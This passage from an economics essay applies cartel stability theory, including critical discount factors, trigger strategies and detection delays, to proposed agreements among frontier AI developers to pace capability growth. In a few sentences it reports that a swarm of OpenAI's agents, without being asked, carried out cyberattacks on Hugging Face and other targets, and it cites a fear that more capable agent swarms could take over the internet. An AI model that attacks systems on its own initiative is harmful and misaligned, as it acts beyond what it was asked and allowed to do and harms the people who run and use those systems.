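# Cartel stability theory applied to restraint agreements among AI firms

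## The proposals to slow down and the questions cartel theory asks

A cartel is a group of rival firms that agree to compete less, usually by raising prices, cutting output or dividing up customers. Cartel stability theory is the branch of economics that tries to explain why some cartels last for years and others collapse within months. It starts from the fact that an agreement can benefit every member and still collapse, because each member may gain even more by breaking it while the others keep it.

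In 2026, executives of several frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, said publicly that their industry should slow down for safety, and some of them want to do it together. Cartel theory may apply to a restraint agreement, an understanding among developers to limit how fast they build or release more capable models. Such an agreement would have a different purpose from a price cartel, but it would still require rivals to give up something each of them wants and to trust that the others are giving it up too.

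### From an open letter to a three-step plan

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank focused on technologies that could endanger humanity, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the legal researcher Felstead (2026) attributes this to mistrust, since no laboratory could be confident that the others would follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, writes instead that a slowdown made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach safety researchers much in the time gained. Felstead's explanation leaves open the possibility that a pause would have served all the laboratories if they had been able to trust it. If Amodei is right, there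 was little to gain from a pause, so better monitoring would not have helped.

*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes how a mutual pause might work. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the other developers, who would stop work on similar models. Work would resume once the developer had dealt with the danger and the model met defined safety thresholds.

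Anthropic moved towards a mutual pause in a June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems doing the research that produces more capable ones. Felstead quotes Anthropic as saying "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is a forecast of Anthropic's own behaviour, and its condition is demanding. Several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic did not stop alone because, it said, doing so would only change which company was in front.

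A month later, more than 1,300 employees from every US frontier developer signed an open letter. The letter, as Fist and Khan describe it in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, called on the government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Later proposals adopted the word "pacing", which means slowing the growth of capability without halting it. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the letter, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a statement in which Anthropic said that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed. The signatories wanted slowing down to be an option, and backing the letter did not commit any company to it.

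Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind since 2023. AI had begun to speed up its own development, roughly since the summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, carried out cyberattacks on the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets. His plan has three steps, which differ in who has to act.

The first proposal is unilateral. Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with ongoing, employee-like access, to check whether the company does what it claims. Anthropic committed to this immediately, regardless of what its rivals did, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers.

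In the second step, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree with one another on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei thinks some of this would need government support, and he asked for an antitrust waiver so the companies could discuss it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies considering such a step, describes pacing agreements as coordinated commitments to slow capability development until safety research catches up.

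In the third step, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states, above all China. The Indian Express reports a ladder of such agreements, with a ban on AI help for biological weapons at the bottom, then testing of powerful models before release, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement further up. Amodei considers a full global pause unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify.

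The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, which attacks the plan, quotes Amodei as calling regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method, since it reaches those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". But laws take time, and The Indian Express quotes him as wanting companies to set standards together in the meantime.

Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, writes that the other chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, "endorsed variations within hours". Altman agreed on the need for pacing and said that OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply amounts to a full endorsement of the plan. Altman's promise about evaluators was a specific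 commitment, but it concerned the first step, which a company can take without any agreement.

Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* describes weeks of private talks among the three companies and reported work on an industry standards body. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

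### What Anthropic does alone and what it wants from the law

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which again rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". It proposes five principles for legislation, alongside some measures that Anthropic is taking by itself. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, puts the timing in the context of Democrats taking control of both houses of Congress in January. The fullest English list of the legal terms is in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the plan. Most of Anthropic's own measures appear in a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

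| Principle | What the law would require of all frontier developers | What Anthropic does without a law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release | Has begun to assess the risks of internal training and use |
| Testing and auditing | Submit to tests by government agencies or licensed third parties; the government may block a model that poses unacceptable risk | According to thezvi, the major developers already test before release, with outside testers too |
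| Embedded evaluators | Admit evaluators from the government or from licensed private organisations | Already works with evaluators inside the company |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Wait perhaps 60 to 90 days at first before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones | Plans to try a 14-day wait |
| Pacing | Meet an agency's safety and security requirements at set capability thresholds, or the agency blocks training or deployment | Has moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January |

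The fourth row is the most informative for an economist because it shows that Anthropic wants the law to impose a wait four to six times as long as the one it will try alone. A firm would be likely to want this if waiting alone put it at a competitive disadvantage that its rivals would share if they had to wait too. This is weak evidence, though, because Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post by a working programmer, notes, so the period may change.

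The six-week delay in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, is a bigger sacrifice. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. According to the same report, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so the company was slowing down from an unusually high speed.

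Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when training starts. The objection is fair, but the post partly answers it by noting that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Some delay therefore probably occurred, but a rival deciding whether to slow down in return would want to know much more.

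In the November plan, either Anthropic acts alone or the government compels every developer. Mutual promises among developers have almost disappeared, because Amodei argues that a single company going back on its word would be enough to put the public at risk. InfoCom reports that he made this argument while welcoming the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Some lawmakers want to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Either kind of binding law would spare the companies from having to trust one another. Until Congress passes one, any joint slowdown depends on the companies finding it worth keeping.

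### Why a firm might break an agreement it favours

Suppose two frontier developers each decide whether to keep to an agreed pace or race ahead. The payoffs are invented and stand for everything a firm cares about, including safety. Each firm gets 10 if both keep the pace and 6 if both race. If only one races, it gets 15 and the other gets 2.

If the rival keeps the pace, a firm gets 15 by racing and 10 by keeping the pace too. If the rival races, the firm gets 6 by racing and 2 by keeping the pace. Racing is better for the firm either way, and the same is true for the rival, so both race and get 6 when they could have had 10. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each confess although both would fare better if both stayed silent. Felstead cites earlier work by Amanda Askell and others that similarly describes competition on AI safety as a collective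 action problem. The example depends on how the firms rank the four outcomes, and a firm that feared a catastrophe enough might rank them differently.

The example also stops after one round, whereas real firms interact repeatedly. A firm that defects, meaning that it breaks the agreement, openly or secretly, while the others keep it, may gain this year but lose profits in later years. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) argue in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission's competition department, that collusion can last when retaliation is likely enough and costly enough to outweigh the short-term gain from cheating.

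Economists distinguish explicit collusion, in which rivals communicate and agree on terms, from tacit collusion, in which they only watch and respond to one another but may arrive at much the same prices. Ivaldi and colleagues concentrate on tacit collusion because antitrust law usually bans explicit collusion, and they allow for mixtures of the two. The AI industry already shows some of each. OpenAI followed Anthropic's public commitment on evaluators with one of its own, while the companies were also talking in private. A restraint agreement with a stated limit would be explicit collusion in the economist's sense, however a court classified it. Talking helps the firms settle on a limit but doesn't change the 15 that a defector can earn.

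Any cartel has to agree on terms, detect defection and punish it. By this standard, the second step of Amodei's September plan is unfinished. Its terms would cover the rate of progress, but it gives no figure. It can use the embedded evaluators from the first step to detect defection. His outline of the three steps includes no penalty for a company that defects, and in the November plan a government agency blocks a model. Ivaldi and colleagues set two requirements for punishment among firms. The loss to the defector must be large enough to deter, and the other firms must find it in their own interest to carry out the punishment, even though retaliation often hurts them too.

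### The conditions that help or hinder collusion

How hard the three tasks are depends on the industry. Ivaldi and colleagues go through the characteristics that matter:

- Number of competitors: more firms hinder collusion, since each has a smaller share of the joint gain and more to win by cheating.
- Market shares: unequal shares often reflect deeper differences between firms, and those hinder it.
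- Entry barriers: these help, because newcomers would otherwise eat away the gain.
- Frequent interaction: this helps, because retaliation can come sooner.
- Transparency: this helps, because firms can see who is cheating.
- Demand growth: this helps if no new firms enter, because there is more to lose later.
- Business cycles and fluctuating demand: these hinder it, because cheating pays best at a peak.
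- Innovation: this hinders it, because a firm that expects to leap ahead has little to fear from retaliation.
- Differences in cost: these hinder it, because firms want different terms.
- Differences in capacity: these hinder it, because firms differ in their power to cheat and to retaliate.
- Product differentiation: the effect depends on how the products differ.
- Contact in several markets: this helps, because firms can retaliate in more than one place.

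They add a group of lesser factors and a separate chapter on collusion over things other than price, including research and development. Innovation is especially relevant to AI because a restraint agreement would be an agreement about innovation itself, whereas in most cartels innovation is an outside disturbance that upsets an agreement about something else.

Competition authorities use a list of this kind when they review mergers. A merger leaves fewer firms in the market, and perhaps more similar ones, so the authority asks whether the remaining firms would find it easier to collude. The authority hopes they would not, while someone using the list to assess a safety agreement wants coordination to be easier so that the agreement lasts. Neither should expect the list to predict what firms will do, since Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory reveals little about whether a particular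 industry will actually collude.

An assessment of a restraint agreement starts with what each developer gains by keeping or breaking it, and how those gains change when the danger is shared or when one firm could win a decisive lead, an advantage so large that rivals can no longer catch up or retaliate. The record of past cartels, and of past agreements to hold back products, provides a check on the theory. The next step is to examine conditions in the AI industry: how many developers there are, how alike they are, which limits rivals could verify, what would deter a breach, and what outsiders (firms able to compete that have not joined) would do. Antitrust law comes next because it affects which forms of monitoring and punishment the companies can use. Motive comes last, because a stable agreement may protect only its members' profits.

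## When keeping the agreement pays: the test with numbers

In the one-round example, a developer did better by racing, whatever its rival did. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) shows when the prospect of losing later profits is enough to change that. A supergame is an ordinary game that the same players repeat without end. Friedman suggested viewing an industry with few sellers as a supergame, since each firm knows it will face the same rivals next period.

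*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) summarises the rule his firms follow. Every firm produces the agreed amount until the market price drops below the level that the agreed output would bring. The firms take the drop as a sign of cheating and compete from then on. Developers could likewise keep the agreed pace until one of them races, and then race for good.

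### One gain now, a loss in every later period

Suppose a developer earns c = 10 in each period if all developers keep the agreement, d = 16 if it alone defects, and r = 6 if all of them race. These numbers are invented, like those in the one-round example. A lone defector earned 15 there, but 16 gives a rounder answer here.

A firm also prefers profit now to profit later. Its discount factor, δ, is how much one unit of profit next period is worth to the firm today, and lies between 0 and 1. Ivaldi and colleagues put the discount factor at 1/(1 + R) for a firm that faces no risk and can borrow freely at interest rate R. An interest rate of 10% a year therefore gives a yearly discount factor of about 0.91.

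A firm that keeps the agreement for ever earns, in present value:

c + δc + δ²c + … = c / (1 − δ)

A firm that defects earns d once and r in every period after that:

d + δr + δ²r + … = d + δr / (1 − δ)

Keeping the agreement pays when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives the test:

δ ≥ (d − c) / (d − r)

The right-hand side is the patience threshold, the lowest discount factor at which keeping the agreement pays. Economists call it the critical discount factor. Here it equals (16 − 10) / (16 − 6), or 0.6.

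| Discount factor | Value of keeping the agreement | Value of defecting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 22 | Defect |
| 0.6 | 25 | 25 | Equal |
| 0.9 | 100 | 70 | Keep |

Defecting is like borrowing 6 at an interest rate of 67% per period and never repaying the principal, because the defector gains 6 at once and then gives up 4 in every later period. Only a very impatient firm would borrow on those terms. If a lone defector could earn 26, the threshold would rise to 0.8. If racing left every firm with nothing (r = 0), the threshold would fall to about 0.38, because a defector would have more to lose.

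The punishment in this version is easy to carry out because racing is each firm's best choice once it expects its rivals to race. It is harder to believe that the firms would race forever, because after a year or two they would all earn more by returning to the agreement. A firm that expected its rivals to forgive it would have much less reason not to defect.

The test leaves out one payoff from the earlier example, the 2 that a developer earned if it kept the pace while its rival raced. That payoff is missing because each firm's calculation assumes that the others will keep the agreement. A firm that doubts its rivals will care a great deal about earning only 2. The test therefore assumes the trust that, in Felstead's account, the laboratories lacked in 2023.

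### How the threshold rises with the number of firms

The number of firms affects the threshold only through c, d and r, so the size of the effect depends on how the firms compete. In a hypothetical industry, four identical firms could earn a total of 100 per period by acting together.

In the simplest model the firms sell an identical product and compete on price. Each earns 25 while the agreement lasts. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes every customer and earns 100. When all of them compete, they push the price down to cost and earn nothing. The threshold is (100 − 25) / (100 − 0), or 0.75. With n firms, each earns 1/n of the total, and the same steps give the formula that Ivaldi and colleagues derive:

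threshold = 1 − 1/n

The condition for sustaining the agreement can also be expressed as a maximum interest rate. Two firms can sustain it at any rate up to 100% per period, three firms at up to 50%, and six firms at up to 20%.

In another standard model, firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. *OPEC as a cartel*, an online tutorial, applies this version to oil producers. Suppose the price falls in a straight line as total output rises, and let m be the gap between the highest price anyone would pay and the cost of a unit. With suitable units, each of n firms earns m²/4n under the agreement and m²/(n + 1)² when all compete. A lone defector expands its output while the others hold back, and earns (n + 1)²m²/16n². Putting these into the test and simplifying gives:

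threshold = (n + 1)² / (n² + 6n + 1)

For the four firms with a joint profit of 100, the defector now earns about 39 instead of 100, because its extra output lowers the price it receives. Under competition, each firm earns 16 instead of nothing. The temptation and the punishment are both much smaller, and the threshold is 0.61.

| Number of firms | Threshold when firms set prices | Threshold when firms set quantities |
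|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Neither model was built for AI development. The price-setting model fits better if customers would quickly switch to the best AI system. If most customers would stay with their supplier for a while, a developer that raced would gain only part of the market, and the quantity-setting model is a better guide. For six developers, the threshold is 0.83 in the price-setting model and 0.67 in the quantity-setting model. Reducing the number of price-setting firms from six to three also lowers the threshold from 0.83 to 0.67.

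Both columns are for identical firms. When firms differ, each must pass the test, so the agreement's stability depends on the firm most tempted to break it. In Ivaldi and colleagues' price-setting model with two firms, a firm with a 20% share needs a discount factor of at least 0.8, because it could win the other 80% of the market by breaking the agreement.

### How delay, growth and a possible end change the result

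So far the rivals have responded after a single period. Suppose instead that a defector goes unnoticed for T periods and earns d in each of them before the others begin to race. The same algebra then gives:

δ to the power T ≥ (d − c) / (d − r)

If the threshold is 0.6 and detection takes three periods, the discount factor has to be at least the cube root of 0.6, which is about 0.84. If detection takes six periods, the discount factor has to be at least about 0.92.

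A period in the model is the time between one opportunity to act and the next, so frequent interaction helps an agreement for the same reason that quick detection does. A developer with a yearly discount factor of 0.5 would fail the test if its rivals could respond only once a year. If they could respond every six months, its discount factor per period would be the square root of 0.5, about 0.71, and it would pass.

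Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of the US government, which bought vaccines in bulk to undermine collusion among suppliers. With fewer and larger contracts, each supplier had more to gain by undercutting the others, who then had to wait longer for a chance to retaliate. AI developers that start a large training run only every few months are in some ways closer to those suppliers than to petrol stations, which can match a rival's price the next day.

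The test also gives the longest detection delay that an agreement can survive. With c = 10, d = 16 and r = 6, a developer with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 would keep the agreement even if defection went unnoticed for almost five years. With a yearly factor of 0.5, the limit is about nine months. At ordinary interest rates, then, impatience alone would be unlikely to break this agreement. Uncertainty about future profits and larger gains from defecting are greater threats to a restraint agreement.

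Growth makes the agreement easier to sustain. If all three profits grow at a rate g per period, the firm's effective discount factor is (1 + g)δ. Growth of 20% per period lowers the required δ from 0.6 to 0.5, while a 20% decline per period raises it to 0.75.

That calculation holds the number of firms constant, but a growing market tends to attract new ones. Vasconcelos's *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets* uses a quantity-setting model to show that a potential entrant can completely undermine collusion among the existing firms, even where all the firms, including the newcomer, could have colluded perfectly after entry. Before the newcomer arrives, defection and the punishment that follows may be more attractive than they would be in a market closed to entry. Rapid growth in demand for AI therefore makes an agreement more stable only to the extent that new developers find it hard to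 catch up.

A chance that the game will end has the opposite effect to growth. If each period has a probability ρ of being the last one worth having, the effective discount factor is (1 − ρ)δ. A firm with a discount factor of 0.9 that sees a one in ten chance of an end has an effective factor of 0.81. On the invented numbers, it would still keep the agreement, but it would defect if the chance exceeded one in three.

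More firms make an agreement more sensitive to the risk that the market will end. For price-setting firms, *Repeated play and collusion in an N-firm Bertrand oligopoly* (2015), a worked example on a personal blog, divides the usual threshold of 1 − 1/n by the probability that the market survives each period. Two firms cannot collude if the market is at least 50% likely to end after each period. The same formula implies that a 25% chance rules out collusion among four firms, and a chance of about 17% rules it out among six, however patient the firms are.

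These changes can be combined because growth and a possible end both alter the effective discount factor, and a delay in detection raises that factor to a power. The table keeps c = 10, d = 16 and r = 6.

| Conditions | Lowest discount factor that passes |
|---|---|
| Detection after one period, no growth, no end | 0.60 |
| Profits grow 20% per period | 0.50 |
| 20% chance per period that the game ends | 0.75 |
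| Detection after three periods | 0.84 |
| Detection after three periods, 20% growth, 20% chance of an end | 0.88 |
| Detection after three periods, 20% chance of an end, no growth | None |

In the last row the required discount factor is 1.05, which no firm can have. A patient firm could still gain from keeping the agreement if it faced only slow detection or only the risk of an end, but not if it faced both.

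A known end date makes an agreement less stable than an uncertain one does. If all firms know which period is the last, each will defect in it, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Since they will defect in the last period whatever happens, keeping the agreement in the period before it brings no later reward, so they defect then too. In the model with these three profits, the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, and the agreement never starts. An agreement to slow down "until 2028" would have this weakness unless the firms expected to renew it or had something else to lose after that date.

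Innovation can also end the game. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two firms, one of which may drive the other out of the market with an innovation. If this happens with probability ρ in each period, the threshold rises from 1/2 to 1/(2(1 − ρ)). The value of winning makes no difference in their model, because a firm is just as likely to win after defecting as after keeping the agreement. Under a restraint agreement, though, defecting would raise a developer's chance of winning, so the formula would understate the temptation to defect.

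The temptation to break the agreement can also change from one period to the next, and the agreement has to hold when the temptation is greatest. Suppose a research breakthrough raises what a developer could earn by racing from 16 to 22 for one period. Its later loss is still 4 per period, so the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.75. Ivaldi and colleagues find the same pattern when demand fluctuates randomly and reaches a peak, so firms that keep an agreement in a normal year may break it in a very good one.

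### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Never being sure whether a rival defected is a much worse problem than finding out late. All the calculations above assume that firms eventually find out, but in many industries they see only possible signs of defection, such as a fall in sales that could have another cause.

*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) uses a game of dice to explain the difficulty. A player who loses 20 rounds out of 50, when chance predicts 15, may just have been unlucky. If the same rate of losses continues for 1,000 rounds, the player will conclude that the die is unfair. The arithmetic supports both judgements. Twenty losses in 50 rounds are about 1.5 standard deviations above what chance predicts, which happens fairly often, while 400 in 1,000 are about seven standard deviations above.

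The economist George Stigler saw detecting secret price cuts as the central problem of collusion. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), he argued that a firm would usually have to infer a rival's secret cuts from the movement of customers. In his simplified model, a firm suspects cheating when it loses unusually many regular customers and one rival gains unusually many of them.

A firm can therefore cheat a little without raising suspicion. With four sellers and 100 buyers, 90% of whom would normally stay with their supplier, a firm can take customers worth 5.8% of its average sales from each rival before that rival becomes suspicious. With 400 buyers, the figure falls to 2.7%, because a larger number of buyers makes it easier to tell cheating from chance. Having more rivals lets a firm gain more undetected, because it can take a little from each.

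Stigler also considers the chance that news of a price cut leaks. If each customer who receives a secret discount has a 1% chance of revealing it to a rival, a discount to 100 customers has a 63% chance of being discovered. With 1,000 customers, discovery is almost certain. The calculation assumes that leaks are independent, which they may not be, but the reasoning carries over to AI. A secret training run that involves hundreds of employees and suppliers has many more chances to leak than a better training method known to three researchers.

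Where detection is weak, Stigler expects firms to set a price only slightly above the competitive one, so that nobody gains much by cheating. Developers that could not monitor one another well might similarly have to accept a speed limit only slightly below the pace they would have kept without an agreement.

Green and Porter modeled Stigler's problem as a repeated game. Each firm chooses how much to produce and sees the market price but not the other firms' output. The price depends on total output and on random changes in demand. The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods and then return to the agreement.

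In this model, the firms go through episodes of punishment even though, in Green and Porter's words, "no firm ever defects". Each firm can work out that its rivals had no reason to cheat, so it knows that weak demand must have caused a low price. Punishment is still rational, because if the firms ignored low prices whenever they believed everyone was honest, each would notice that it could overproduce without being punished, and they would soon start cheating.

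A simplified version, which Ivaldi and colleagues take from the economist Jean Tirole, shows how costly this can be. Two firms each earn 10 in a normal period, and a lone defector would earn 20. In some periods demand disappears and nobody sells anything. A firm without sales cannot tell whether demand has failed or its rival has undercut it, so it starts a price war, in which both earn nothing. The firms choose the shortest war that still deters cheating. The next table gives the results for invented numbers and a discount factor of 0.9.

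| Chance per period that demand disappears | Shortest war that deters cheating | Value of the agreement if firms could see one another's prices | Value when they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 periods | 90 | 77 |
| 30% | 4 periods | 70 | 36 |
| Above 44% | No war is long enough | Less than 56 | No agreement |

When demand disappears more often, the firms need longer wars and fight more of them, so their losses rise quickly. At 30%, the agreement loses almost half its value because neither firm can be sure whether the other has cheated, even though neither does.

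Green and Porter believed that the American rail freight industry of the 1880s had worked much like their model. They give the example of an industry that has, on average, one ten-week episode of punishment a year, and say these figures are close to Porter's estimates for the railways. Such an industry would be in a price war about a fifth of the time. In this model the price wars keep the cartel going, though an observer might take each one as proof that it had failed.

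For developers, the equivalent of an unexpectedly low price might be a rival's model that is much more capable than the agreed pace seems to allow. The rival may have broken the agreement, or it may have found a better method while keeping to it. Under Green and Porter's logic, the others would have to respond in either case by racing for some time, because otherwise the next developer could race and claim to have been lucky. A price war costs a cartel some profit, but a race would bring back the danger that the developers had agreed to reduce. Better monitoring is therefore worth more to a restraint agreement than to a price cartel that would lose as much money in a price war as the developers would in a race.

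Green and Porter also assume that firms cannot single out a suspected cheat, so every punishment hurts all of them. This would suit developers badly, because punishment would mean a general race. If developers could penalize one company alone, they could avoid that race, but they would need evidence of who was responsible.

### Many agreements can pass the same test

A discount factor above the threshold means that firms could keep an agreement if they had one, but it doesn't mean that they will reach one. Racing forever is also stable at every discount factor, since a firm that expects all its rivals to race can do no better than race too. Two industries with identical profits and equally patient firms could therefore differ, with one racing and the other keeping an agreement, because their firms expect different things of one another.

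Folk theorems are results in game theory about how many outcomes repeated interaction can support. Fudenberg and Maskin proved one of the best known. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* (Green, Marshall and Marx, 2013) explains that, according to such theorems, sufficiently patient firms can sustain the monopoly outcome, among many others, without a central body to enforce it. The theorems cover how firms operate a cartel once they have agreed what to do, but not how they choose one outcome over the others.

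The invented numbers illustrate how wide the choice of agreements is. A developer with a discount factor of 0.9 would keep an agreement that paid it 10 per period when defection paid 16, but it would also keep one that paid as little as 7. Developers might disagree for a long time about which agreement to adopt, particularly if different limits favoured different companies.

Talking helps with this. Green and colleagues give the example of two petrol stations in a small town. Each buys petrol at $2.00 a gallon, and together they would earn most by charging between $2.90 and $3.00. They can see each other's posted prices but can also compete in less visible ways, such as loyalty rebates. Green and colleagues suggest that the stations might manage a price of $2.10 without ever speaking, $2.15 after one conversation at the start, and $3.00 with regular communication. The prices are illustrative,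 but the reason regular communication helps more than one conversation also applies to AI firms. A single conversation can settle the terms, while continuing contact lets firms clear up suspicious events before they lead to punishment.

In the price-setting model, firms below the threshold can sustain no collusion and firms above it can sustain the full monopoly price. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that this sharp division is peculiar to so simple an example. In general, firms within a range of discount factors can sustain some restraint, but less than they would like, and more patient firms can sustain more. Developers that fail the test for a demanding limit may therefore pass it for a modest one. Suppose a milder limit paid each developer 8 and a lone defector could earn only 10. The threshold would then be (10 − 8) / (10 − 6), or 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the original agreement.

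The test requires firms to know roughly what c, d and r are. Green and Porter's model assumes an industry that is stable over time, in which every firm has an accurate idea of its competitors' costs. The railways of the 1880s came close enough to this for Porter to estimate a model from weekly records. Frontier developers would have to guess what a rival could gain by racing with an AI model that nobody has built yet, and their guesses could change with each new generation.

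## How shared danger and a decisive lead change the test

In the numerical test, a developer that races, like a firm that undercuts a price cartel, earns more for one period and then loses the benefit of the agreement. But racing to build more capable AI differs from cutting a price in ways that change the result.

A firm that undercuts its cartel takes customers from the other members but puts nobody in danger. A developer that races may help cause a disaster that ruins it along with everyone else, so it has a private reason to hold back that a price-cutter lacks. That reason may be too weak on its own. An opinion article in the Catalan newspaper El Món points out that others share the benefit of a company's caution, while the company bears the loss alone if it falls behind.

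A firm can also reverse a price cut overnight, and the customers it took can go back, but a lead in capability lasts longer. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers that can each work at any speed up to a common maximum. Suppose they agree to work at half speed, but one works at full speed for six months before its rival notices. It then has a lead equal to three months of full-speed work, and its rival can't catch up as long as it stays at full speed.

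A price war at least benefits a cartel's customers while it lasts, but punishment by racing endangers the developers that carry it out, so they would have a strong reason to stop early. In the earlier example, with a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the agreement was worth 100 and defection was worth 70, with 16 coming at once and 54 from the endless race that followed. If the others returned to the agreement after one period of racing, defection would be worth 102. Deterring it would take two periods. Penalties other than racing would avoid this problem if the developers could find any that worked.

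### Adding a decisive lead and a disaster to the numbers

Suppose that defection also brings a 10% chance of a decisive lead worth 500 in present value, five times as much as the agreement. The defector still earns 16 at once. After that it has a 10% chance of the 500 and a 90% chance of the 54 that later racing was worth before:

16 + 0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 54 = 114.6

Defection is now worth about 115, more than the 100 from keeping the agreement. The developer is as patient as before and its rivals notice the breach just as quickly, but one time in ten its lead is decisive and they can do nothing about it. Defection is the better choice whenever the chance of a decisive lead is above about 7%.

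Now add a chance x that defection causes a disaster that wipes out everything the defector would have earned later, including the decisive lead. Only the first 16 is safe, so defection is worth:

16 + (1 − x) × 98.6

This falls below 100 once x exceeds about 15%, and restraint is again the better choice. The next table shows how much danger is needed to offset other probabilities of a decisive lead worth 500.

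| Chance that defection wins a decisive lead | Value of defection if there is no danger | Chance of disaster above which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | Restraint pays without any danger |
| 5% | 92 | Restraint pays without any danger |
| 10% | 115 | 15% |
| 20% | 159 | 41% |
| 30% | 204 | 55% |

In the last row, a developer would keep to the agreement only if it thought racing was more likely than not to ruin the company. A developer close to a decisive lead is therefore the hardest to hold to an agreement, even if it takes the danger seriously.

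The 15% figure assumes that the agreed pace is perfectly safe. If the agreement left a one-off 5% chance of disaster, racing would have to carry about a 19% chance for restraint to be the better choice. The calculation also counts only disasters that ruin the developer. If one disaster in three ruined it and the rest harmed only other people, the total chance of disaster from racing would have to be about 44%.

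Ivaldi and colleagues' earlier two-firm example showed that the prospect of a drastic innovation undermines collusion even when the innovation endangers nobody. They treat this as a variant of cost differences, since a firm with much lower costs has little to fear from a price war. An outsider's innovation has the same effect, because the cartel's profits disappear either way. They conclude that competition authorities need to worry less about collusion in markets driven by innovation.

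A restraint agreement that worked would reduce this threat to its own stability, because slowing innovation would make a drastic innovation less likely. Under the formula for two firms, lowering the chance of a drastic innovation from 30% to 10% per period would lower the patience threshold from 0.71 to 0.56. A defector would raise that chance again, and the example represents this as a 10% chance of a decisive lead.

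### When developers disagree about the danger

Suppose one developer thinks racing has a 5% chance of ending in disaster and another thinks the chance is 30%. Defection is worth 110 to the first developer and 85 to the second. Their average estimate of 17.5% is above the 15% threshold, but the agreement still fails because the less worried developer breaks it.

The more developers an agreement includes, the more likely it is that at least one will judge the danger too low to justify restraint. If each developer independently had a one in five chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 36% with two developers and 74% with six.

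Better terms might keep the less worried developer in the agreement. If the agreement gave that developer 11 per period and the more worried one 9, both would do slightly better by complying. But every developer would then have a reason to claim not to be worried, and its rivals could not easily check what it believed.

Developers may also disagree because the danger depends partly on who is racing. Amodei wrote in his November essay that developers can change the size of AI risk by what they do, so it is unlike a dice roll with fixed odds of disaster. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this to mean that operational excellence and moderate caution could make the risks acceptable, but he doubts that they could. A developer that trusts its own safeguards might think that its rivals' racing is dangerous but its own is fairly safe. If every developer thought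 this way, they would all want an agreement, but each would feel safe breaking it.

Incidents may bring these estimates closer together. In September, Amodei urged every frontier developer to act as if the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had happened to it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A rival that shared this fear would raise its estimate of the general danger. But it might still doubt that such damage would ruin its own business, and under the test, only the prospect of that ruin would restrain it.

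### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

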